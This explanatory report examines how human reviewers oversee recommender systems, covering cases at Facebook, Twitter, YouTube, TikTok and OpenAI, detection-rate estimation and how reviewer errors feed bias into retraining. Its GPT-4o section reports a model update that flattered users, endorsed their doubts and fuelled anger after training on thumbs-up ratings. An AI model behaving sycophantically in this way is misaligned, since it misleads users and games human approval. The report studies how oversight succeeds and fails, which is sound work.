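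Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, summarises research in which explanations reduced excessive reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the whole task alone. In other studies, explanations increased excessive reliance. Someone reviewing a recommender can check little in the explanation "this video ranked first because you watch cooking videos", but can compare the claim "this version raises the share of exposure going to the top 1% of videos from 30% to 34%" with the logs.

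Evidence from practice also supports asking people to judge first. In Allegheny County, caseworkers assessed a report and made their own recommendation before they ran the tool. But judging first does not remove the software's influence. Everyone in the dot experiment guessed before seeing the algorithm's estimate, and many still moved strongly towards it. Judging first saves little labour, because the reviewer has to do the task without help before considering the advice.

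Working in groups may also help, although nobody has isolated its effect in the child welfare studies. Cheng and colleagues saw staff discuss uncertain cases together, and Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams. For launch reviews, an operator could ask two people to assess the evidence separately before they discuss it.

Walter's simplest test of oversight compares results with a human reviewer to what would have happened without one. An operator could do this with old launch proposals whose long-term effects it already knows. Suppose it mixes 20 proposals that caused a slow bias with a larger number of harmless ones, and reviewers who don't know the outcomes reject 10 of the 20. Their estimated detection rate is 50%, but with so few faulty proposals the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. Estimating the rate to within about 10 points would take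 roughly 100 faulty proposals. The operator would also have to count the harmless proposals the reviewers rejected, since someone who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate.

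## What has human monitoring caught and missed in deployed recommenders?

To correct a fault in a live recommender, people have to notice it, work out its cause and persuade someone in charge to change the system. Any of these steps can fail, and the remedy depends on which one does. Better measurement helps when staff cannot see a fault, but not when managers have heard the warning and decided against a change.

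The table lists seven published cases. One involves GPT-4o, a chatbot model rather than a recommender, but OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings and released a faulty version after a favourable A/B test, as the operator of a recommender might do with a new ranking model.

| Case | What went wrong | Who noticed, and how | Time until a correction | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking goal | Divisive posts gained reach | Staff researchers, from user surveys and publishers' complaints | Nearly two years to a partial fix | The chief executive |
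| Facebook's demotion fault | Posts that should have lost reach gained it | Engineers, from a surge in misinformation | About five months | Engineers, once they found the bug |
| Twitter's political amplification | The mainstream right gained more reach than the left in six of seven countries | Twitter's researchers, from a holdout | No cause established | Twitter |
| YouTube's borderline videos | The system recommended misleading videos | Outside critics, then paid raters | Months, with a partial rebound | YouTube |
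| YouTube's user controls | Videos like those users had rejected kept appearing | Users, then a randomised test by Mozilla | Unknown | YouTube |
| TikTok's "For You" feed | Some users got long runs of videos about sadness or body image | TikTok in part, then the European Commission | Case still open | TikTok, under threat of a fine |
| GPT-4o update | The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger | Some testers before launch, then staff watching early use | Three days after the release began | OpenAI |

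### Facebook's researchers and the 2018 ranking goal

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of its News Feed managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research linking passive viewing to poorer well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

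Facebook measured its success with a points system for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of a group or strangers. The point values were the same for friendly and angry comments. Before multipliers, a family photo that got 200 likes and 5 significant comments would earn 350 points, while a post that insulted a political party and got 20 likes and 40 significant comments would earn 1,220.

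Facebook received warnings about the change within months. In the summer of 2018, its data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, many of whom felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that divisive posts were spreading widely while articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously enough to cite it in a memo about the change's "unhealthy side effects".

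In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team blamed the algorithm for making its posts more negative. The team estimated that the negative share had risen from half to 80% after the ranking change. The party may have been using the algorithm as an excuse. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the ranking had changed what people posted as well as what others saw, and each new log would contain more hostile posts for the next model to learn from. Reviewing individual posts would not have stopped this, because a hostile post about a rival party can comply with every rule.

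Facebook's main metrics looked better than its surveys. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. A reviewer would expect to see gains on the target alongside complaints about quality if a system had overfitted to a proxy metric.

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist also proposed limiting reshares that reached people who were neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted would attract comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

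Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This meant that a change intended to correct MSI could be rejected for lowering it. A ranker that stops rewarding angry comments will usually produce fewer comments, so a more effective correction was more likely to be rejected.

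Facebook's problem was therefore mainly a failure to act. Nearly two years passed between the first surveys and the partial fix, and the company did not announce wider tests of a similar change for political posts until August 2021. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said Facebook had come to think that the drawbacks of relying on engagement for such sensitive subjects outweighed the benefits. Andy Stone, a spokesman, objected that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, but Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim about which posts the algorithm favoured. Engagement-based ranking remains contentious. In July 2026 the European Commission found that Facebook and Instagram violated the Digital Services Act, partly because of their personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital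 Services Act* (2026).

### A launch that went ahead despite testers' doubts

OpenAI faced a similar choice between good metrics and a less precise warning, but reversed its decision within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a launch review went wrong. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Developers train such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting it to produce more answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

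The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the combined changes weakened the main training score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

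Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- **A small A/B test** suggested that users liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

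The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared, because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then get high ratings from the next group of users.

The testers had noticed something but had not identified it as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable numbers and later called its decision to launch "the wrong call". The choice is harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers also have doubts about good updates. Suppose 10 of 100 updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Acting on every doubt would stop 8 harmful updates and delay 18 harmless ones. Although most of the doubts are mistaken, this is worthwhile if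 a harmful release does more than 2.25 times as much damage as a needless delay.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Late on Sunday, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could act this quickly partly because flattery is visible in a single conversation. A weekend of monitoring would not have been enough for anyone to recognise the slow rise of crime stories in a news feed, which no single session would reveal.

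OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. Facebook's researchers would have needed a similar rule to override the condition that MSI must not fall.

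### Effects that people saw but could not explain

Having the authority to change a recommender is not much use to people who do not know what to change. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Outside fact-checkers had reviewed posts from accounts that repeatedly spread false claims. The system was supposed to show those posts to fewer people, but it gave them up to 30% more views, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

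The engineers could not find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. According to internal documents, the fault was introduced in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. People seem to have noticed the effects soon after they appeared, and most of the delay after that was in finding the cause.

The fact-checkers had identified the right accounts, but software failed to apply their judgement, so checking more posts would not have helped. A more useful test would compare the exposure of flagged posts with that of similar unflagged ones. If flagged posts stopped losing reach, engineers would know the demotion step had failed and could look for the cause there, instead of starting from a general rise in misinformation.

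Meta disputed how serious the fault was. The internal report called it a "massive ranking failure" that exposed as many as half of all News Feed views to possible risks. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, told The Verge that Meta had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its metrics. He later said the story had "vastly overstated" the bug, TechHQ reported. Both descriptions could be accurate. If posts from the flagged accounts made up 0.2% of views, a 30% increase would raise that to 0.26%, a small change in the total even if the faulty software handled half of all views. Without the underlying figures, outsiders cannot tell how many more people saw false claims.

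Twitter had better evidence of an effect but knew even less about its cause. When the company introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a feed that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this holdout to study posts by elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020. The paper defined a party's amplification as the percentage by which personalised ranking increased the share of users who saw at least one post by that party's politicians.

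| Country | Main left or centre-left party | Main right or centre-right party |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 43% (Liberals) | 167% (Conservatives) |
| United Kingdom | 112% (Labour) | 176% (Conservatives) |

These were the largest gaps. The right-wing party also had a statistically significant advantage in the United States, Japan, France and Spain, but not in Germany. Huszár and colleagues did not find that the algorithm favoured extreme parties over moderate ones. They also found no significant link between an individual politician's amplification and their party.

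The individual and party results can both be right because a party's politicians may reach the same people. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and personalised ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 to 200 users. In the first party, the politicians reach different people under both feeds, so the party's audience doubles from 200 to 400. In the second, they reach different people under the older feed but the same 200 people under the personalised one, so the party's audience stays at 200. Someone monitoring only individual accounts would have missed this difference between the parties.

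Users in the holdout still saw posts that people with personalised feeds had shared, so the holdout was not perfectly isolated. Huszár and colleagues think this probably made the measured effects smaller than the true ones. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing, partly in response to the experiment.

In October 2021, Twitter said that it had identified what was happening but that finding out why was much harder. One possible explanation is that parties use Twitter in different ways. The company argued that amplification is a problem if it results from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. This distinction is difficult to apply. If one party's posts attract more replies, and the algorithm ranks posts with more replies higher, then the result depends on both users' behaviour and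 a design choice that Twitter could change.

The company said it needed more analysis to decide what to change, if anything. VentureBeat reported that the team responsible for that work, ML Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, was cut in the mass layoffs of November 2022. The investigation depended on keeping those staff, unlike the measurement, which had continued for years because it ran automatically.

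Researchers outside the company have since found similar patterns. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users more partisan posts and more expressions of anger than a chronological feed did. In the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, now called X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment without the company's cooperation (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

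Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised the share who prioritised issues important to Republicans by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who followed conservative accounts from 8.0% to 11.7%. It did not significantly change party loyalty or hostility between supporters of different parties. Switching off the algorithmic feed for people who already used it did not significantly change their political attitudes.

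Gauthier and colleagues think this happens partly because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced to them. A late correction may therefore leave some of the effect in place. If Twitter had changed its ranking in 2021, the accounts users had begun following since 2016 would have continued to shape both kinds of feed.

### Did YouTube's raters reduce misleading recommendations?

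In January 2019, after pressure from legislators and the public, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included claims that the Earth is flat and promotions of fake miracle cures. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content.

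YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) describes how people and software shared the work of reviewing videos. Outside evaluators judged videos using public guidelines. Each video received up to nine opinions, and certified experts evaluated subjects such as medical treatments. YouTube trained models on the evaluators' consensus, which then reviewed hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. Stray later proposed the same method for intelligence reports.

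By the autumn of 2019, after more than 30 changes, Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. What that figure means depends on how YouTube identified borderline videos. Suppose people spend 1,000 hours a day on them, and the model recognises the videos responsible for 800 of those hours. If demotion cuts the 800 hours to 80, a measurement based on the same model shows a 90% drop. The true drop is 72%, because the other 200 hours are unchanged and not measured. YouTube does not report what share of borderline videos its raters and models miss.

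Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked YouTube's recommendations from outside the company. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, they collected more than eight million recommendations over 15 months. Every day they took the latest video from each of about 1,000 news and information channels and recorded what YouTube suggested next. They trained their own software to recognise conspiracy videos from transcripts, descriptions and comments.

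Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of these recommendations in late 2018 and fell briefly to 3% in June 2019. But when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share began to rise again after May 2019, and by February 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced its plan.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose one source video has a million views, another has 10,000, and each has 20 recommendations beside it. At first, one of the recommendations beside the popular video and five of those beside the other lead to conspiracy videos. Later, the numbers are two and one. The unweighted share of recommendations leading to conspiracy videos falls from 15% to 7.5%, while the share weighted by views rises from 5.2% to 10%. An operator that only counts recommendations would report an improvement even though more people come across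 the videos.

Neither YouTube's figure nor the outside one establishes how much harm the change prevented. YouTube could measure what people watched, while Faddoul and colleagues could see only the videos suggested to a visitor without an account or viewing history. In a test, about a fifth of the videos their software classed as conspiratorial were not. But they used their own definition of a conspiracy video rather than YouTube's.

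Researchers found that YouTube rarely promoted videos on the three subjects it had named in public: the flat Earth, miracle cures and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Other conspiracy theories, such as claims that the American government was in secret contact with aliens, still appeared regularly. This suggests that the system worked best on subjects people had already singled out, although the researchers could not see how YouTube chose the videos for evaluation.

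The intervention may also have moved interest to milder videos. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) examined links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. People shared fewer of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending, but Reddit users shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels in general. The study tracked trends without a randomly chosen control group, so something else may have caused the increase.

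YouTube says it had extended its changes to every market where it operates by March 2021. Its *External evaluators and recommendations* explains that the company still uses outside evaluators to assess and train its recommendations. YouTube has since loosened some of its rules about misinformation. For example, CBS News reported that it retired its separate COVID-19 restrictions in 2024, but those rules concerned which videos it would remove, not how it ranked the rest.

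### Did users' corrections change their feeds?

YouTube's users could also see unwanted recommendations and had buttons for rejecting them. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a randomised test of whether those buttons worked. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group, or no signal in the control group. The extension then recorded what YouTube recommended next.

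For Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos. Each pair contained a video that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended afterwards. The assistants counted the recommendation as bad if the two videos were too similar. The study gives the share of bad recommendations that each feedback signal prevented, compared with the control group.

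| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

All four signals Mozilla tested had some effect, so its results support a weaker claim than its conclusion that people were right to feel the controls did not change their recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" was better at reducing recommendations from the rejected channel than at preventing similar videos. The rejected channel supplied 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group that sent this signal, a reduction of about three-quarters.

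The percentages in the table also come from pairs that software had selected as likely to be similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that only about 2.3% of recommendations in the whole control group were bad. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* acknowledges that someone who rejects one recommendation may still want to see the subject again.

Such a low rate makes it hard for people to judge the buttons from their own feeds. Suppose the best signal cuts bad recommendations from 2.3% to 1.3%. Someone whose button did nothing would have a 10% chance of seeing no bad recommendations in the next 100, while someone whose button worked would have a 73% chance of seeing at least one. In Mozilla's survey, 39.3% of participants noticed no change and 27.6% said that the unwanted videos had stopped, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. Only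 a comparison between groups could show whether the button had made the difference, because participants could report what they saw accurately and still be wrong about the cause.

Mozilla also found that people sent more feedback when the button was easier to use. Excluding the heaviest users, volunteers who saw the new button sent feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls. More feedback would give an operator more evidence of what people dislike, but it would change recommendations only if the ranking gave it enough weight.

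These results apply to YouTube's buttons as they worked in 2022. Meta's October 2026 plain-language controls let people make more specific requests, but an auditor would need the same kind of control group to tell whether the feed changes as requested.

### TikTok and the first challenge to engagement-based ranking

Regulators can compel a company to act when its own staff cannot. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed under the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people more and more of a subject that interests them. The Commission was worried about subjects including sadness, isolation, mental health struggles and body image.

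As with the rise in crime stories, reviewers who check items one at a time would be unlikely to notice this, because a video about loneliness might be harmless or even helpful on its own but harmful when someone sees fifty in a row.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but had not properly analysed them or set up suitable safeguards. The law treats assessing risks and reducing them as separate duties. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission faulted TikTok's assessment under Article 34 and its countermeasures under Article 35. Recording a risk, as Facebook's researchers did in their memos, is therefore not enough to meet a company's obligations.

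Commission officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network. It followed preliminary findings in February about TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations, and others in July about the protection of minors. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide revenue of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

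Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. TikTok can also examine and contest the evidence behind the November findings, so they do not yet prove that it broke the law or that its feed harmed anyone. If the Commission confirms them, other very large services with similar feeds will have reason to check their own assessments for risks they identified but did little about.

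### How many faults go unnoticed?

The accounts of these seven cases show that staff monitoring a system can notice serious problems, but none reports what share of problems they noticed. Target measured a 58% detection rate for its monitoring system, but that figure is for a language model scoring individual recommendations, not people.

Counting published cases would not produce a rate either, because the public hears about some kinds of fault much more often than others. Hagey and Horwitz could describe the warnings at Facebook because researchers had written them down and the documents reached a newspaper. A company without such researchers would have no memos to leak. Engineers who find a problem before launch and quietly fix it rarely have a reason to announce it, and a slow bias that nobody notices never becomes a published case.

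Suppose a group of companies has 100 faults in a year, distributed as follows.

| What happened to the fault | Actual number | Number that became public |
|---|---|---|
| Staff noticed and corrected it | 60 | 2 |
| Staff noticed but did not correct it | 10 | 5 |
| Staff never noticed | 30 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **8** |

Failures to act made up 63% of faults in the eight public cases but 10% of all faults. Staff missed one in eight of the public faults but almost one in three overall. The public cases therefore make monitors look better at noticing problems than they are, and companies look worse at correcting them.

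Companies' announcements, by contrast, are skewed toward successes. YouTube had good reason to publicise a 70% drop in viewing, more than it would have had for a 7% drop. Twitter published an unflattering result that it could not explain, and that disclosure is valuable partly because it is unusual.

An operator could estimate how many faults its monitors miss by having two teams look for them independently. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it found the same share of all faults, its 20 are 40% of the total, so there were about 50. By the same reasoning, the second team found 30% of all faults. Together the teams found 29 and missed about 21.

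Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It depends on the two teams searching independently. If both teams use the same dashboards, they will tend to find the same obvious faults. With 12 faults in common instead of 6, the estimated total would fall from 50 to 25, and the first team's apparent detection rate would double to 80%. A drift that the dashboards didn't measure would not affect the estimate, so the second team would need a different source of evidence, such as random traffic or interviews with users.

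## Can reviewers' decisions feed new bias into the system?

A fault that reviewers miss can spread if the operator treats their approval as evidence that nothing was wrong. Approved items stay in the feed and collect clicks, and some operators, including YouTube, train models directly on people's judgements. Mistakes that reviewers miss or introduce therefore help shape the system's next version.

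### The argument that small failures cascade

Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* that weak human review of a recommender can compound small failures into large ones. Their short workshop position paper contains no new data. In one of their examples, a person checks data for a conversational recommender. What a user types may make sense only in context, so the reviewer can misjudge it and lead the system to make a poor association. The resulting recommendations may look suitable at first but become less and less useful. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues warn that, at worst, this could end in model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they learn from the output of earlier models.

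In 2021 Sambasivan and colleagues published "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", based on interviews with AI practitioners. It describes "data cascades", in which neglected data problems cause growing trouble at later stages. Kennedy and colleagues apply the term to recommenders and blame cascades on poor data, poor system design and insufficient oversight. The 2021 interviews concerned high-stakes uses of AI, so they do not show how often cascades happen in feeds or shops.

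Kennedy and colleagues discuss social media, shopping and education, where software that chooses a student's next lesson can affect how far the student advances. Teachers usually see only dashboards, summaries or test results afterwards. Suppose a maths app wrongly classifies a student as unable to do fractions because of two careless answers. It sets easier exercises, the student gets them right, and the teacher sees a row of good marks. Nothing on the dashboard would show that the student could have done harder work.

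In shopping, reviewers may have to choose between their employer's interests and the customer's, for example if the system favours the platform's own products. In the social media case, moderation is better for some languages and accounts than for others. All three cases describe places where review could fail, but none follows an actual error through several rounds of training.

### Do overseers get it right only half the time?

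Kennedy and colleagues also state that human overseers gave "correct" oversight only about half the time. They cite *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the hiring and lending experiment described earlier, but it does not support the claim. Its 55% figure is how often professionals followed the AI's strongest recommendations, whether or not the advice was good. Rejecting a discriminatory recommendation would be correct oversight, but it would lower that figure.

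In the report, professionals without AI advice picked applicants who performed about as well as applicants chosen at random, and advice did not improve their choices. This result concerns how well professionals predict applicants' performance, not whether they can catch a faulty system.

Kennedy and colleagues attribute the lapses mainly to people's loyalty to their organisation's goals. That explanation comes from the 13 follow-up interviews, and the experiment did not measure how much loyalty affected decisions. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission team that ran the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Overseers who ignore advice can still put bias into the log, even though they are not passively approving the system's errors. In the experiment, professionals were less likely to choose applicants from a country other than their own.

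### How approval can hide an error

The cascade argument does not depend on the 55% figure. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject 20 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 good ones. They approve the other 935, of which 80 (8.6%) are wrong.

The error rate among approved recommendations is slightly lower than the original 10%, but the 80 remaining errors are now labeled as approved by a person. If engineers use the approved set as a test, a new model will lose points whenever it corrects one of those errors. The rejections are even less reliable, because 45 of the 65 rejected recommendations were good. A model trained to avoid what reviewers rejected would learn mostly from their mistakes.

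More generally, let *d* be the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of good items that they wrongly reject. Then

odds of an error after review = odds before review × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*).

Review lowers the error rate only if *d* is greater than *f*. In the example, *d* is 20% and *f* is 5%, so review helps a little overall, but it can still harm one group.

Suppose half of the 1,000 recommendations are in English and half in Polish, with 50 errors in each language, and most reviewers read Polish poorly. They catch 18 of the English errors but only 2 of the Polish ones, and they wrongly reject 10 good English items and 35 good Polish ones. The totals are the same as before, but the error rate, which was 10% in both languages before review, is now 6.8% in English and 10.4% in Polish.

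Now suppose each new model repeats the error rates of the approved data, and reviewers keep the same habits.

| Rounds of review | Error rate in English | Error rate in Polish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 12.0% |

After five rounds the overall error rate is about 6.5%, so a manager who looked only at the total would think review was working well. Counting rejections by language would not reveal the problem either, because in the first round reviewers reject 28 English items and 37 Polish ones, so they appear to check Polish more strictly.

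### Models can amplify a bias, and people can absorb it

The calculation assumes that a model repeats the bias in its data, but a model may instead exaggerate that bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports this effect in experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" for 65% of new groups.

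Inconsistent answers seem to have caused the exaggeration. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it also leaned 3 points towards "sad". When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it called every group sad. If answers are otherwise unpredictable, a model matches the most answers by always giving the more common one, which here made up 53% of them. Reviewers who share a slight preference and are otherwise inconsistent could therefore produce a much more biased model than consistent reviewers with the same preference.

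The researchers then tested whether the network's bias could pass back to people. A new group of 50 people first judged faces without the network and chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. Next, they judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers in these rounds were "sad" 56.3% of the time, rising to 61.4% in the last block. They gave those answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias from earlier examples rather than copying it.

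Working with another person did not have this effect. People changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 11% of disagreements with a human partner. When the researchers presented the network as a person, its bias still spread, but less, so part of the difference came from the label.

People may not notice that a system is influencing them. In a test with moving dots, participants thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise found no significant relation between how much professionals said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. Asking reviewers whether the system has affected them is therefore a weak check.

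Later experiments suggest that the bias can persist after the advice stops, at least briefly. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to classify tissue images for a fictitious disease by checking whether dark or light cells were more common. Half the students had help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of image.

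| Images | Students who had AI help | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's weak type, with its advice on screen | 35% wrong | 1% wrong |
| The AI's weak type, after its removal | 26% wrong | 1% wrong |
| New images with equal numbers of dark and light cells | 76% matched the AI's bias | 39% matched it |

The task was easy, as the 1% error rate shows, yet students still repeated the AI's mistake in cases where it had given them no advice. But good advice had a lasting benefit too, as students who had used the AI made slightly fewer errors on the other images after it was removed. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate.

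All these tasks were artificial and short, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. Some evidence from outside the laboratory also points against the effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two patterns of error across subjects had a correlation of 0.87, presumably because the models had learned from the same media and public debate as the forecasters. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. If forecasters had been absorbing the models' errors, it should have stayed high. However, the questions also changed between the two periods, which may explain the drop. The paper suggests that a model may instead act as a "bias lock", confirming an error that a person might otherwise have corrected.

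### Unequal checking

Reviewers can also bias the data by checking some people's posts more carefully than others'. Kennedy and colleagues cite a 2022 assessment by the organisation Business for Social Responsibility, which found that Meta automatically detected potentially rule-breaking posts at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. This was probably because Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. The gap was in the software, but Kennedy and colleagues attribute such gaps to underinvestment in human oversight.

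Retraining can widen a gap like this. Suppose people write 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 in each break the rules. The operator finds 700 of them in the first language and 200 in the second. If these decisions become training data, the recorded violation rate will be 0.7% in the first language and 0.2% in the second, and the model may come to treat the first language itself as a warning sign. The data will also label 800 rule-breaking posts in the second language as acceptable.

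Human review can also treat accounts unequally. Kennedy and colleagues use Lévesque's term "analog privilege" for the concentration of human oversight on high-value accounts. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5% of everyone's harmless posts, and staff recheck only the blocks on large accounts, reversing four out of five of the wrong ones. Large accounts then lose 1% of their harmless posts and small accounts lose 5%. A model trained on the final decisions would learn to block harmless posts from small accounts about five times as often.

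Choosing items for review by expected reach, which saved the most money in the earlier cost example, would create this inequality. An operator can reduce it by reserving some random checks for each language and account size.

### Reviewers who take the blame

Kennedy and colleagues also warn that reviewers could become "moral crumple zones", Elish's (2019) term for people who absorb the blame when a system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In the Polish example, an inquiry could find that reviewers had approved all 48 missed errors, even though the operator had assigned people who could barely read the language.

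The way managers assign blame may also distort the data. If managers punish reviewers for approving bad items but not for rejecting good ones, reviewers have a reason to reject whatever they don't understand. This would raise *f* in the formula above, most of all for items in unfamiliar languages or on unfamiliar subjects.

Trying harder may not help a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had inserted errors into the figures. People caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. The bonus was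 small, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best.

In the opinion essay *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among reviewers, developers and the people their decisions affect. Reviewers who can talk to developers can ask them to fix a recurring fault, instead of rejecting the same kind of item every day.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

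Researchers have tested some ways to keep reviewers' mistakes out of the data, while others are still only proposals.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the ranking | Tested, but people still absorbed bias from earlier answers |
| Warning reviewers about errors | Tested, with partial protection |
| Two independent reviewers | Indirect evidence only |
| Planted test errors | Tested as a measurement, but not as a way to make reviewers more careful |
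| Separate storage of approvals and independent labels | Proposed |
| Freedom from sales targets | Proposed, with some support from interviews |

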